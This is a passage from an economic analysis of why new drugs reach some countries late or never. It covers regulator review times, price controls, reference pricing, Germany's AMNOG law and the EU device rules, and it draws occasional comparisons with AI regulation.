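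Europe is the exception. Nearly nine-tenths of its lag came from the EMA's longer review, a delay that has no counterpart under the AI Act. The typical company applied to the EMA within three weeks of its first application anywhere, but among drugs that went to the FDA first, the average gap before an application to the EMA was about six months.

These medians describe only the drugs for which companies applied. Japan's regulator reviewed 49% of the 241 drugs, so if the rest are counted as still waiting, the median drug had not reached Japan by the end of 2022. At each agency, at most 2% of drugs went through review without approval, though this could miss applications that companies withdrew when they expected a refusal. Nearly all the drugs missing from Japan, Australia and Canada were missing because no company had applied to sell them there.

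Companies were more likely to bring important drugs abroad than other drugs. Papanicolas and colleagues classed a drug as having moderate to high value if an official body in Canada, France or Germany had judged it at least a moderate improvement on existing treatment. Australia's regulator reviewed 87% of these drugs but only 54% of the rest. The median submission gap in Australia was 8.1 months for the more valuable drugs and 24.3 months for the others. In Canada the gaps were 5.8 and 14.8 months. In Japan the gap was about the same for both groups, but the regulator reviewed 73% of the more valuable drugs and 41% of the others.

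This resembles the earlier prediction that companies will withhold minor products before flagships, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The two groups add up to all 241 drugs, so the low-value group apparently includes drugs that none of the three bodies rated. Any drug that its company did not launch in Canada, France or Germany would therefore be counted as low-value.

Drugs of higher value still reached regulators about six months earlier on average after Papanicolas and colleagues adjusted for price, market size, accelerated approval and whether the drug treated cancer or a rare disease. Applications also came earlier in larger markets and for drugs with higher launch prices, while drugs for rare diseases reached regulators about four months later than others. The researchers do not claim that any of these associations is causal. They used list prices, and many buyers pay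 less.

### Fast reviews and late applications in Japan

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research organisation in London, publishes yearly figures for six regulators. The table combines its 2024 results, as reported in *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025), with the 2025 submission gaps from *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

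| Regulator | Median approval time, 2024 (days) | Median submission gap, 2024 (days) | Median submission gap, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 | 727 | 807 |
| United States | 356 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 363 | 262 | 670 |
| Australia | 369 | 219 | 700 |
| EU | 430 | 49 | 69 |
| Switzerland | 444 | 417 | 569 |

Al-Faruque's article twice gives the year of the first two columns as 2014, apparently in error. Swissmedic (2025) gives the same 444 days in its account of the CIRS study for 2015–2024, and *Japan Edges out FDA for Fastest Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reported that Japan's median for 2014 was 306 days.

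Japan had the fastest review and the longest submission gap in 2024. Its regulator, the PMDA, reviewed applications 66 days faster than the FDA, but typically received them two years after companies first applied elsewhere. Even if the PMDA had approved every drug on the day it received the application, Japan would still have been more than a year behind the United States.

The submission gap for Canada more than doubled within a year, and Australia's more than tripled. This is partly because the numbers are small (CIRS counted 24 Canadian and 33 Australian approvals in 2024), so a few old drugs can move the median. A longer gap can also reflect better access, since a late application lengthens the measured lag but gives patients a new drug. PMDA's *ドラッグ・ラグの試算*, the Japanese regulator's estimate of the drug lag, puts the typical interval between American and Japanese applications at 0.4 years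 in fiscal 2022 and 2.0 years in fiscal 2024. The PMDA attributes the latest increase to late applications rather than slow reviews, and says one cause was that companies had finally applied for drugs long missing from Japan.

A yearly gap therefore needs to be read alongside a count of the drugs that never came. *Study notes disparities in new drugs approved in the US and Japan* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that almost half of the US-approved drugs in a study of first approvals from 2005 to 2022 were still unavailable in Japan at the end of 2024.

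IQVIA's *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026), published by the European drug industry's federation, found that only 4% of 647 new substances had approval from all seven regulators it studied. But it counted only approvals between 2021 and 2025. A drug approved in the United States in 2020 and in Europe in 2021 is counted as missing from the United States, and one first approved in December 2025 had almost no time to win approval elsewhere. The 4% is therefore far too low as an estimate of the share of drugs that eventually reach all seven markets.

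### What the dates cannot explain

Approval is also only one step towards patients getting a drug. *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports the median time from the first clinical trials to reimbursement, when insurance starts to pay. It was 8.9 years in Germany, 9.3 in the United States, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. Germany was slightly faster than the United States despite the EMA's slower reviews, and France took about two years longer than Germany although the same EU licence covers both.

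The larger difficulty is that the same submission dates can have several explanations. If a company applies in Australia 18 months after it applies in the United States, it may expect a difficult review, a low price, or too few patients to justify the effort. The regulator may therefore be the reason for a late application even though the company decides when to apply.

Safety concerns can also delay an application by holding up the trials it depends on. Wardell and Lasagna report that large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Britain and other countries kept using them in the meantime. A company can't apply until it has finished its trials, so all the lost time would fall in the submission gap rather than the review.

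Swiss data suggest that regulators can influence when companies apply. Across all procedures in 2025, the typical application for a new drug reached Swissmedic 405 days after it reached the FDA and 362 days after it reached the EMA, according to Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026). The gaps were only 79 and 66 days for the eight drugs that went through the Access Consortium, in which five countries share the work of review. They were 460 and 610 days for drugs on a route that lets Swissmedic rely on a foreign regulator's decision, as expected when applicants need that decision first. But companies choose their route, and those already planning to apply everywhere at once would naturally choose the Access Consortium, so the procedure may not have caused the whole difference.

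Slow review by itself seems to deter few applications. In the study by Papanicolas and colleagues, the EMA took longer to review drugs than any other regulator, yet companies applied there almost as soon as they applied to the FDA. Australia's reviews were two and a half months shorter than the EMA's, but none of the 241 drugs went there first. The EU has more than fifteen times as many people as Australia, which may be enough to explain why companies accept the longer wait. But a regulator can review drugs quickly and still require expensive evidence, and prices also differ between the two markets, so we can't tell from launch dates alone how much of Australia's delay comes from its size.

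## Statistical studies of why drugs arrive late or never

Economists have tried to separate the effects of market size, prices and approval rules on launch dates by tracking when many drugs launched in many countries. They have good evidence that companies withhold drugs from countries where they expect to earn little, and some evidence that companies do so to protect higher prices elsewhere. They have much weaker evidence on the effect of approval rules.

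### The hazard model

Most of the studies estimate a *hazard*, the chance that a drug not yet on sale in a country goes on sale there in the next period. Danzon and Epstein followed launches in 15 countries from 1992 to 2003 and found an average hazard of 3.8% per quarter for newer types of drug. If that hazard stayed constant, about 14% of these drugs would reach a given country within a year of their first launch anywhere, 54% within five years and 79% within ten.

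The usual version of the model is

hazard = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where t is the time since the drug's first launch anywhere and h₀(t) is the baseline chance at that age. Each x is a feature of the drug, the company or the country, such as the size of the market, and each β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the chance. For a yes-or-no feature such as price control, x is 1 or 0. A β of −0.153 then multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.153), or 0.86, so a drug that is still missing has a 14% lower chance of arriving in each period.

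Unlike an average delay, the hazard model also uses the drugs that never arrived, because every month without a launch lowers the estimated chance.

### Expected price and market size

Danzon, Wang and Wang (2003), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 drugs that first went on sale between October 1994 and October 1998. By September 1999, they had found 1,167 launches across 25 countries, about 55% of the possible total. The drugs launched most often in the United States (73), Germany (66) and Britain (64), the three countries where companies did not need government approval of their prices before launch. Portugal got 26, New Zealand 28 and Japan 13. Countries that got fewer drugs also tended to get them later. The average delay was 4.2 months in the United States and 23.5 months in Japan.

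Price laws are hard to compare, so the researchers estimated the price a company could expect for a new drug from the average price of drugs already on sale for the same kind of illness. Many governments set the price of a new drug by looking at these older drugs, so a company can use them to predict what it will be paid. On these estimates, doubling the expected price raised the hazard of launch by about 18%, and doubling the expected number of doses sold raised it by about 7%. Some of this reflects national wealth, and among countries with the same income per head the figures fall to about 11% and 5%.

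Prices differ so much between countries that even these modest effects can substantially change a drug's chance of launching quickly. In the model, a drug had a 50% chance of arriving within a year if its expected price was two standard deviations above average, about 33% if the price was average, and 20% if it was two standard deviations below.

AstraZeneca, a drug company, paid for this study and employed one of its authors, and the industry benefits from evidence that price control keeps drugs away from patients. But one of the study's comparisons is hard to dismiss on those grounds. The EU had licensed 29 of the 85 drugs centrally, so companies gained permission to sell each of them in every member state at the same time. Of those 29 drugs, 23 reached Sweden, 12 reached Spain, 8 reached Italy and 5 reached Portugal. Since approval was the same in all four countries, the remaining explanations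 are the bargaining over price and insurance cover, and the companies' own decisions about where to sell.

But the comparison can't show whether EU approval delayed drugs, because any such delay would have affected Sweden and Portugal equally. Comparing AI releases between member states couldn't show whether the AI Act delayed them either, since the Act applies in every member state.

Danzon and Epstein later used more detailed, quarterly prices and separated newer types of drug from the older types they were displacing. During the study period, companies made 58% of the possible launches for the newer types but only 15% for the older types. A 10% rise in the prices of competing drugs raised the launch hazard for the newer types by 0.054 percentage points, from 3.8% to about 3.85%. For the older types, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

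That effect is small, and it appears only when the study looks at price changes over time within each country and class of drug. When the study compared countries directly, the effect disappeared or changed sign, which the paper attributes to other differences between countries. Unlike the earlier study, it also found no effect of market size, possibly because governments push hardest for low prices on drugs they expect will sell in large quantities. The drug industry partly funded this study too.

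### Price control and patents in 76 countries

The economist Margaret Kyle's 2007 study, *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies*, compared countries by their type of price control. According to Cockburn and colleagues, it covered launches in 28 countries from 1980 to 2000 and found that price controls slowed launches and reduced the number of countries a drug reached. Companies that had launched in a low-price country were also less likely to later launch in a high-price one. Her 2006 study of the G7 countries focused on differences between companies. Danzon and Epstein report that it also found that price controls reduced the chance of launch, but that the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the model.

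Danzon and Epstein doubt Kyle's 2007 estimates because she classified countries using information from 2000 and 2002 and applied those classifications to the previous twenty years. For example, she listed seven countries as capping what insurers would pay for groups of similar drugs. They say only the Netherlands had a comprehensive system of this kind, and it began in 1991. Errors like this can hide a real effect or create a false one.

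Cockburn and colleagues studied a wider range of countries and recorded how patent and price laws changed over time. Of the 642 drugs they followed from 1983 to 2002, 45% reached ten or fewer countries within a decade. Strong price control lengthened launch lags by about 25% in their main estimate and by more than 80% when they used instrumental variables. Patents of 18 years or more on the drug itself shortened lags by about 55%, compared with no such patents.

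These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so they are close to ordinary percentages only for small changes. A lag that is "80%" longer on this scale is more than twice as long, and one that is "55%" shorter is only 42% shorter. The simulations by Cockburn and colleagues are easier to interpret because they give the time it takes for a quarter of drugs to reach a typical country. They use estimates that adjust for more features of each country.

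| Policy | Main estimates (years) | Instrumental variables (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No patents, no price control | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| No patents, strong price control | 5.95 | 10.34 |
| Long product patents, no price control | 3.18 | 1.42 |

The two sets of estimates differ because governments choose their policies. If price control were most common in countries where public insurance pays for nearly every new drug, companies would have a reason to launch there despite the low prices. A simple comparison would then understate how much price control deters launches.

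An instrumental variable influences whether a country adopts a policy but has no other connection with drug launches. This lets researchers estimate the policy's effect using only the variation in policy that the instrument predicts. Cockburn and colleagues used two main instruments: how far a country's political institutions restrict policy changes, and whether its government is on the left, right or centre. In a second version they added ethnic and linguistic diversity, the origin of the legal system and the number of regional trade agreements.

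The estimated effects of patents and price control both grew. For patents, a likely reason is that some countries adopted strong laws but enforced them poorly, so the simple comparison understated the effect of a well-enforced patent. For price control, the larger estimate implies that countries with strict controls attracted drug companies in other ways that the data didn't capture.

But the instruments may be linked to launches in ways the method doesn't allow for. For instance, a left-wing government might control prices and also spend more on health. Cockburn and colleagues also compared each country with itself before and after it changed its policy, which requires no instruments. They found that the lag was about a third longer under price control, much closer to the main estimate. Price control almost certainly delays drugs, but the finding that it more than doubles the wait depends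 on the instruments.

### Withholding drugs to protect prices elsewhere

External reference pricing can lead a company to stay out of a country where it could sell at a profit, because a low price there would reduce its income in richer countries. In 2012 every European country in Maini and Pammolli's study used this kind of pricing except Britain, Denmark, Germany and Sweden. Italy looked at the average price across the EU, including Poland, while France looked only at prices in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain. A low price in Poland could therefore lower the price in Italy directly, but the price in France only indirectly, for example through Italy.

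Danzon and Epstein had already found signs that companies held drugs back from low-price EU countries for this reason. They couldn't fully separate the effect of reference pricing from the effect of traders buying drugs cheaply in one member state and reselling them in another, because their data did not show where resold drugs came from. Maini and Pammolli instead built the pricing formulas into a model of the company's launch decision, using European sales of 481 drugs from 2002 to 2012, but they left out the resale trade.

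They first estimated how much of each drug a country would buy and at what price, including how closely its government followed its own formula. Italy and Spain followed theirs closely, while France and the Netherlands seemed to ignore theirs. For 87 drugs whose patents had expired by the end of 2012, they then compared the total revenue from launching everywhere at once with the total revenue from delaying the launch in one country. For more than 70% of these drugs, a delay in at least one country would have increased total revenue. Most of the countries where this was often true were in Eastern Europe, where drugs did arrive late. This match is fairly strong evidence, because the calculation did not use data on actual delays.

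It is harder to say how much of the actual delay was deliberate, because the data record when a drug arrived but not when the company applied to sell it. If a drug reached Lithuania three years after its EU licence, the company may have applied at once and waited years for the government's decision, or it may have waited almost three years to apply and then received a quick decision.

Maini and Pammolli's model allows for both. Each year the company decides where to apply, and each application has some chance of slipping to the next year, for example because price negotiations drag on. Maini and Pammolli can't observe that chance, but they can put bounds on its size.

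For the upper limit, Maini and Pammolli assume that companies always applied as soon as they could, so that all the delay was slippage. They base the lower limit on companies' revenue. If slippage were rare, a company could choose almost exactly when to launch in each country, and a well-timed plan would have earned more than companies did on average. Maini and Pammolli assume that companies maximize profit, so slippage must have been common enough to keep them from timing their launches that well. They simulated several launch plans and rejected any level of slippage at which one of the plans would have earned more than the companies' actual average revenue.

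In Eastern Europe, this left slippage accounting for 69% to 100% of the yearly chance of delay. At the lower figure, reference pricing could still have a large effect on the average delay, because the chance applies again every year. If a drug has a 65% chance of being delayed each year, its average delay is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9 years. If removing reference pricing cut that chance to 69% of its original level, or about 45%, the average delay would fall to about 0.8 years.

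The average drug was a total of 15.3 years late across the eight Eastern European countries, or almost two years in each. Maini and Pammolli estimate that without reference pricing, the total would be between 6.8 and 15.3 years. In their published 2023 article, they put the effect of reference pricing at "up to one year per drug" in each of eight low-income countries. One year is the upper limit of their 2019 estimates, and the lower limit is no effect.

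An effect of zero seems unlikely. In a 2004 survey, drug makers reported how long each government took to decide on price and insurance cover. In Western Europe, countries with slow decisions also had long delays, but the two were unrelated in Eastern Europe, where drugs often arrived much later than the decision times could explain. A shortage of manufacturing capacity doesn't explain the delays either. According to Maini and Pammolli's online appendix, about 22% of launches had still not happened by the end of the year in which a drug's sales volume peaked, when the company could evidently make enough of it.

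Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The model treats every delay that reference pricing can't explain as slippage, even when a company stayed away because the market was too small, so it may understate total deliberate withholding. It also uses list prices, so if rich countries received large secret discounts, companies had less to lose from a low price elsewhere than the model assumes. Executives told Maini and Pammolli that such discounts in Europe ranged from a few percent to the low teens, too little to change the estimate much.

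Maini and Pammolli suggest that the EU could pay companies to stop holding drugs back. A lump sum of about €18 million per drug would cover what the average company loses by applying everywhere at once. For about 27 new drugs a year, that comes to just under €500 million. At best, each payment would bring a drug forward by about a year in countries with 80 million people, at a cost of 23 cents per person. If deliberate delay is really half as long, each payment would bring a drug forward by about six months at best.

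The proposal also depends on the EU being able to work out what each company would lose. A flat payment of €18 million would be too little for the maker of a drug with large sales in Italy and Spain, and a windfall for a company that would have launched its drug everywhere anyway.

### Approval rules are mostly missing from the data

These studies measure expected earnings in some detail, but they contain little information about approval.

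| Study | Drugs and countries | Measure of price control | Measure of approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzon and colleagues | 85 drugs, 25 countries | Average price of competing drugs | None, but 29 drugs had the same EU licence |
| Danzon and Epstein | 375 drugs, 15 countries | Average price of competing drugs, newer and older types separately | Whether a drug first launched after central EU approval began |
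| Cockburn and colleagues | 642 drugs, 76 countries | Strong control, or weak or none | World Bank score for quality of bureaucracy |
| Maini and Pammolli | 481 drugs, 25 countries | Each country's reference pricing formula | None, since nearly all the drugs had European approval |

None of these measures records how much evidence a regulator demands. The score used by Cockburn and colleagues comes closest, if better bureaucracies screen drugs more carefully. Scores one standard deviation better were associated with lags almost 50% longer for drugs the FDA had not approved. For drugs it had approved, the difference was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

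We would expect that pattern if careful regulators mainly delayed weak drugs. But a good bureaucracy may also work faster, which could hide any delay that stricter standards cause for good drugs. Companies had also paid for trials that satisfied the FDA, so meeting another country's standard may have required little extra work. A country that copies an existing AI safety rule might likewise cause less delay than the first country to adopt it.

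Danzon and colleagues included only drugs that had reached the United States or Britain. They had good reason to exclude drugs that could never have met strict standards, but this also removed many of the drugs that strict standards were most likely to keep off the market, which made approval even harder to study.

Japan is the main evidence in these data that approval can matter a great deal. It had the highest expected prices of the 25 countries and one of the largest markets, yet it got only 13 of the 85 drugs. After adjusting for price and volume, a drug not yet launched was 6% as likely to launch in a given month in Japan as in Britain. Danzon and colleagues blame slow approval of both drugs and prices, and Japan also required trials on its own citizens. Their explanation relies on ruling out alternatives in a single country, but low profits can't explain the Japanese figures.

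The EU began approving drugs centrally in 1995. In their appendix, Maini and Pammolli plot launch delays across Europe and find them much shorter for drugs approved after that date. They think cheaper and faster approval contributed. But the plot doesn't adjust for anything else that changed, and Danzon and Epstein found no clear change in launch speed for drugs first sold from 1996 onwards.

The price estimates give a rough sense of how much a safety rule's cost alone might matter. In the first study by Danzon and colleagues, halving the expected price lowered the hazard by about 15%. If a company treats compliance costs like lost revenue, a rule that costs it 5% of its revenue in a country would lower the hazard by about 1%. This estimate could be too low for small markets, where a fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue, and it leaves out fines and time spent waiting for a decision.

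All four datasets also include only drugs that a company launched in at least one country. If a demanding regulator in a large market led a company to abandon a drug during its trials, the drug would reach no country and would not appear in the data.

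## Before-and-after studies of changes in the rules

When a country changes its rules, researchers can look for drugs that companies stopped developing as well as drugs they launched late. A comparison of countries at a single time can't separate the effect of a rule from that of wealth, prices or medical habits. Most of these differences change slowly, so comparing a country with its own recent past largely removes them. Science and business also change over the same years, so researchers subtract the change in another country that kept its old rules:

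effect = change where the rule changed − change where it stayed the same

This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the new rule. It can mislead if companies react to the rule's announcement before it takes effect, or if the rule also affects the comparison country, as it may when the same companies sell in both.

### Stricter approval in the United States after 1962

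The United States got far fewer new drugs after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new drugs in 1957–1961, 93 in 1962–1966 and 76 in 1967–1971. Over the same period, the FDA's average approval time rose from about 7 months to 27.

The missing drugs probably included many that worked, although the head of the FDA argued in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had held steady. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%, about as steeply as their number, though sales are an imperfect measure of medical value. Ratings that the economist Sam Peltzman collected from hospitals and other expert bodies also suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

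The law was not the only possible cause of the shortfall in new drugs. Companies may have already made the easiest discoveries during the 1950s boom. The thalidomide disaster could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new legislation, and advances in toxicology made safety testing more expensive. Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from demand before 1962 and attributed the whole shortfall to the law, so his estimate includes any effect of these other causes. Another economist, Martin Baily, estimated the effect of exhausted research opportunities separately, but that effect almost disappeared when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data.

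Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British patients. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, they calculated the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there per unit of research spending about five years earlier.

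| Period | New US drugs per $1 million of research | New British drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If worldwide causes explain the British fall, something specific to the United States cut productivity there by a further half. More detailed estimates of this extra factor, which allowed for trends over time, ranged from 1.8 to 2.3. Grabowski and colleagues conclude that the 1962 law at least doubled the research cost of a new drug, which would explain more than a third of the total increase in that cost. They attribute the rest to causes that Britain shared.

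The timing of the decline supports the view that regulation contributed to it. The productivity of American drug research fell by three-quarters in 1962–66, even though most of the research behind those years' drugs was paid for before the law passed. A gradual shortage of ideas probably wouldn't have caused such a sudden fall, but a new efficacy requirement could have stopped many drugs already in development.

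The main weakness is that the British figures begin in 1960, which leaves only two years before the American law, too few to show whether the countries had been following the same trend. Other errors probably make the estimate of the law's effect too low, because the method counts the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. British companies developed some of their drugs for the American market, so the American law would have raised their costs too. The British safety reviews that began in 1963 may also have lowered British productivity. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of these reviews, but their estimate was a drop of about 30%, and they had only eleven years of data.

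Britain later provided a partial check on the result. It began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, and its productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, compared with 26% in the United States.

These figures measure drugs that companies never finished developing, but the law also changed where companies launched the drugs they did finish. Before 1962, American companies introduced most of their discoveries at home first. Afterwards, a growing share reached Britain first, or reached Britain but never the United States. According to the foreword to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, the United States introduced new drugs at just under half the worldwide rate before 1962 and at little more than a fifth of the worldwide rate in the following decade.

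The shift abroad took years, partly because companies could not export a drug from the United States while the FDA was reviewing it. In the meantime, Britain also received fewer American discoveries. A measure like Wardell's, of how much sooner drugs reached Britain than the United States, would miss this loss because a drug that reaches neither country does not affect the gap between them.

### Joint and separate approval

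Before 1995, a company that wanted to sell a drug throughout Europe had to apply in each country. From 1995, it could instead apply once to the EMA, or have other countries recognise one country's approval, and within a few years companies used one of these routes for nearly every new drug. Maini and Pammolli found that launch delays were much shorter after 1995. They suggest that joint approval also made it harder for governments to protect domestic drug makers from foreign rivals.

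But delays kept falling long after joint approval began. *Does health technology assessment compromise access to pharmaceuticals?* (Büssgen and Stargardt, 2022) reports that the average delay in six European countries fell from 25.0 months for drugs first sold in 2003–2009 to 14.3 months for those first sold in 2011–2017. Part of this fall is an artefact, because the data end in mid-2020, too early to include very long delays for the newest drugs. *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets* attributes the decline from 2000 to 2017 to globalisation and to companies' greater capacity for large launches. If these factors were already shortening delays in the 1990s, joint approval explains only part of the earlier improvement. Switzerland, which kept its own approval system, would be a natural comparison.

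Britain made the opposite change in 2021, when new EU licences stopped covering Great Britain. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, reported in 2024 on drugs approved in the year to December 2023. Britain had approved 4 sooner than the EU and 56 later, and by March 2024 it had still not approved another 8.

Separate approval clearly created a gap, but not necessarily because companies lost interest in Britain. The British regulator offered a shorter review to companies that already had EU approval, so any company using that route would be approved in Britain later than in the EU. These figures also cover approvals rather than sales, so they don't measure how much longer patients waited.

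Japan is trying to reduce what its officials call *drug loss*, in which companies never bring a drug to the country. In March 2023 its health ministry counted 143 recent drugs that the United States or Europe had approved and Japan had not. No company had begun developing 86 of them in Japan. Since December 2023 the ministry has generally let Japanese patients join an international trial without a separate early trial on Japanese volunteers. In 2024 it also began to pay higher prices for drugs that arrive early.

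Delay figures are a poor test of these reforms, because Japan's average delay rises when companies finally apply to sell drugs that have long been missing there. The reforms could therefore succeed while the average gets worse. A better test would count how many of the 86 drugs reach Japan and compare the result with a similar group of drugs missing from a country that did not change its rules.

### Drugs withdrawn from Germany after 2011

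Germany's 2011 drug law, AMNOG, regulates prices rather than safety, but it produced an unusually clear record of drugs leaving the market. A company can launch an approved drug at any price it chooses. It must also submit evidence comparing the drug with existing treatment, and a committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers judges whether the drug has any added benefit. The company then negotiates a lasting price with the insurers. This price originally took effect a year after launch, but since a reform in November 2022 it has applied from the seventh month. The company can leave the negotiations within two weeks of the first meeting and withdraw the drug, or stop supplying it later. *The AMNOG procedure*, by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the evidence, notes that Germany does not keep any drug off the market for offering poor value.

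Büssgen and Stargardt tested whether the law also delayed launches. They compared Germany with Austria, Czechia, Italy, Portugal and Britain, none of which made a major change to its own rules at the time. They left out 2010, in case companies had rushed to launch before the law took effect. The average delay fell by 7.1 months in Germany, from 17.0 to 9.8, and by 11.4 months in the other five countries, from 26.6 to 15.2. Germany's delay therefore fell by a little over four months less, and their full model attributes a delay of 4.3 months to the law. They found no effect when they repeated the test as if the law had begun in 2008, which is consistent with parallel trends.

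However, this result depends on measuring the change in months. In percentage terms, delays fell by 42% in Germany and 43% in the other countries, which suggests no effect. Germany started with the shortest delays of the six, so it had less room to improve. To match Portugal's fall of 13.5 months, companies would have had to cut the average German delay to three and a half months. Britain is the fairest comparison because it started from a similar level, and the estimated effect relative to Britain is only 2.0 months, too small to distinguish from chance.

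The share of new drugs that reached Germany rose from 82% to 90%. Büssgen and Stargardt estimate that the law increased it by about six percentage points, whereas critics of such laws expect a decrease. The evidence is weak, though. Their abstract gives a 0.9% probability of seeing an effect this large by chance, but the text gives 9.9%, which fits the figures in their table better. They also count a drug as available in Germany even if it launched there and later left the market.

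Staab, Walter and colleagues (2018), in *“Market withdrawals” of medicines in Germany after AMNOG*, found that companies withdrew 22 (16%) of the 139 products assessed between January 2011 and June 2016. They withdrew ten at the start of negotiations and the other twelve at other stages. Companies had also withdrawn three other drugs but later brought them back, two of them once a price was settled.

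Not all 22 cases show the effect of the law. The makers of two drugs gave up their licences throughout Europe for commercial reasons. A third product, live maggots for cleaning wounds, remained available in German hospitals.

In *The Impact Of Price Regulation On The Availability Of New Drugs*, Stern, Pietrulla and colleagues (2019) studied 138 drugs that entered Germany between 2012 and 2016. Companies withdrew 25% of the drugs without a proven added benefit and 2% of those with one. The study has no comparison country, so it can't show how many of these drugs companies would have withdrawn without the new law. But under that law, companies could expect a low price for drugs with no added benefit, which probably explains why they withdrew those drugs more often.

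*BPI-AMNOG-Daten 2022*, from a German drug industry association, reports a similar rate of exit, with one in eight drugs having left the market after assessment.

Surveys of what companies might do are much less informative. After Germany tightened its price rules again in 2022, vfa, an association of research-based drug companies, surveyed its members and reported that the new law could affect 30 drugs or approvals over two years. But vfa (2026) reports that Germany received an average of 40 new drugs a year in 2020–2024, up from 32 in 2015–2019. The new law applied during only the last part of 2020–2024, so the increase doesn't prove the warning wrong. Testing the warning would require checking which of the 30 arrived.

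### Medical devices under stricter EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is closer to AI regulation because it concerns safety and covers software that helps diagnose, monitor or treat illness. It followed a scandal in which a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation requires more clinical evidence and moves many software products into a higher risk class, where an independent certifier must assess them before sale. This assessment requirement is stricter than the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which don't require a certificate.

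Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, surveyed companies that make medical software. The table separates what the companies had done from what they were considering.

| What companies said they did because of the regulation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling at least one existing product | 8 | 35% of the 23 with two or more products |
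| Cancelled a new product | 6 | 23% of the 26 planning one |
| Left the EU, or were leaving, with at least one product they still sold elsewhere | 6 | 17% of all 35 |
| Were planning or considering closing down | 10 | 29% of all 35 |

In the abstract, Svempe describes six companies as "exiting the EU market", but the survey question was about leaving with at least one product, so some of the six may still sell others there. The companies may also have stopped selling the discontinued products everywhere. In that case the regulation would still have done harm, but Europeans wouldn't be missing out on something sold elsewhere.

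The larger problem is that only 35 of the roughly 654 companies emailed replied. If none of the others had dropped a product, the true share would be about 1%. Companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and respondents decided for themselves whether the regulation was to blame. Respondents whose products had moved into a higher risk class did not report significantly heavier burdens than the rest. We might expect a difference if the new requirements explained the answers, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

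Trade associations have given much higher figures. BVMed, which represents German device makers, warned that up to 30% of medical devices could become unavailable. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (Gandjour, 2026) models the deaths that missing devices might cause in Germany, but its withdrawal rates come from surveys and warnings like this one, so its results are not evidence that the devices were withdrawn.

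It may also be too early to count withdrawals. The EU has repeatedly given makers of older devices more time to comply, and they now have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. In its proposal to revise the regulation, the European Commission (2025) called these extensions a short-term way to reduce the risk of shortages. It also found that flaws in the rules affect the availability of devices. Some companies may wait until the final deadline to withdraw old products, and others may have predicted withdrawals partly to win an extension. The number of products eventually withdrawn could therefore be higher or lower than today's surveys suggest.

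Some software makers can avoid the regulation without leaving the market. Sixteen of the 35 companies said that certification isn't worthwhile for products sold to individual consumers. Svempe suggests that companies in this position sell their programs as wellness products instead, which the medical rules don't cover. The software then stays available, but without the safety checks that the regulation was meant to add.

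### American prices and European launches

In May 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to seek *most-favoured-nation* prices for drugs, so that Americans would pay no more than the lowest price in comparable rich countries. European approval rules stayed the same, but a low price in Europe could now reduce a company's revenue in the United States, its largest market.

Maini and Pammolli's condition for delay shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose Americans buy 100 doses of a drug at €10 and a European country would buy 10 doses at €5. Launching in Europe would earn the company €50, but if the American price then fell to €5, it would lose €500 in American revenue. Even if the lower price applied to only a fifth of American doses, the company would lose €100, twice its European revenue.

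There is still little evidence that companies have acted on this incentive. Simon-Kucher's *Rethinking global launch sequencing* (2026) says that most-favoured-nation pricing and tougher assessments of new drugs are changing the order in which companies launch. The firm advises drug companies on pricing, and its article offers professional opinion rather than a count of late launches. If both pressures are growing at once, a simple comparison of launches before and after 2025 would mix their effects.

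Companies can also protect the American price by charging more abroad. Bristol Myers Squibb announced in September 2025 that it would sell Cobenfy, a new schizophrenia drug, in Britain at its American list price. If a health service refuses to pay such a price, patients may go without a drug that has formally launched, and researchers who look only at launch dates would miss this.

A better study would compare European countries. The American policy uses prices in rich countries, so it should delay launches in Germany or Denmark more than in Bulgaria. If launches slow equally in all three, something else is probably the cause, unless companies fear that a low Bulgarian price would lower prices elsewhere through Europe's own reference pricing.

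### Apps after the EU's data protection law

Mobile apps are more like AI products than drugs are, because they cost little to distribute and companies can withdraw them almost instantly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, led about a third of available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

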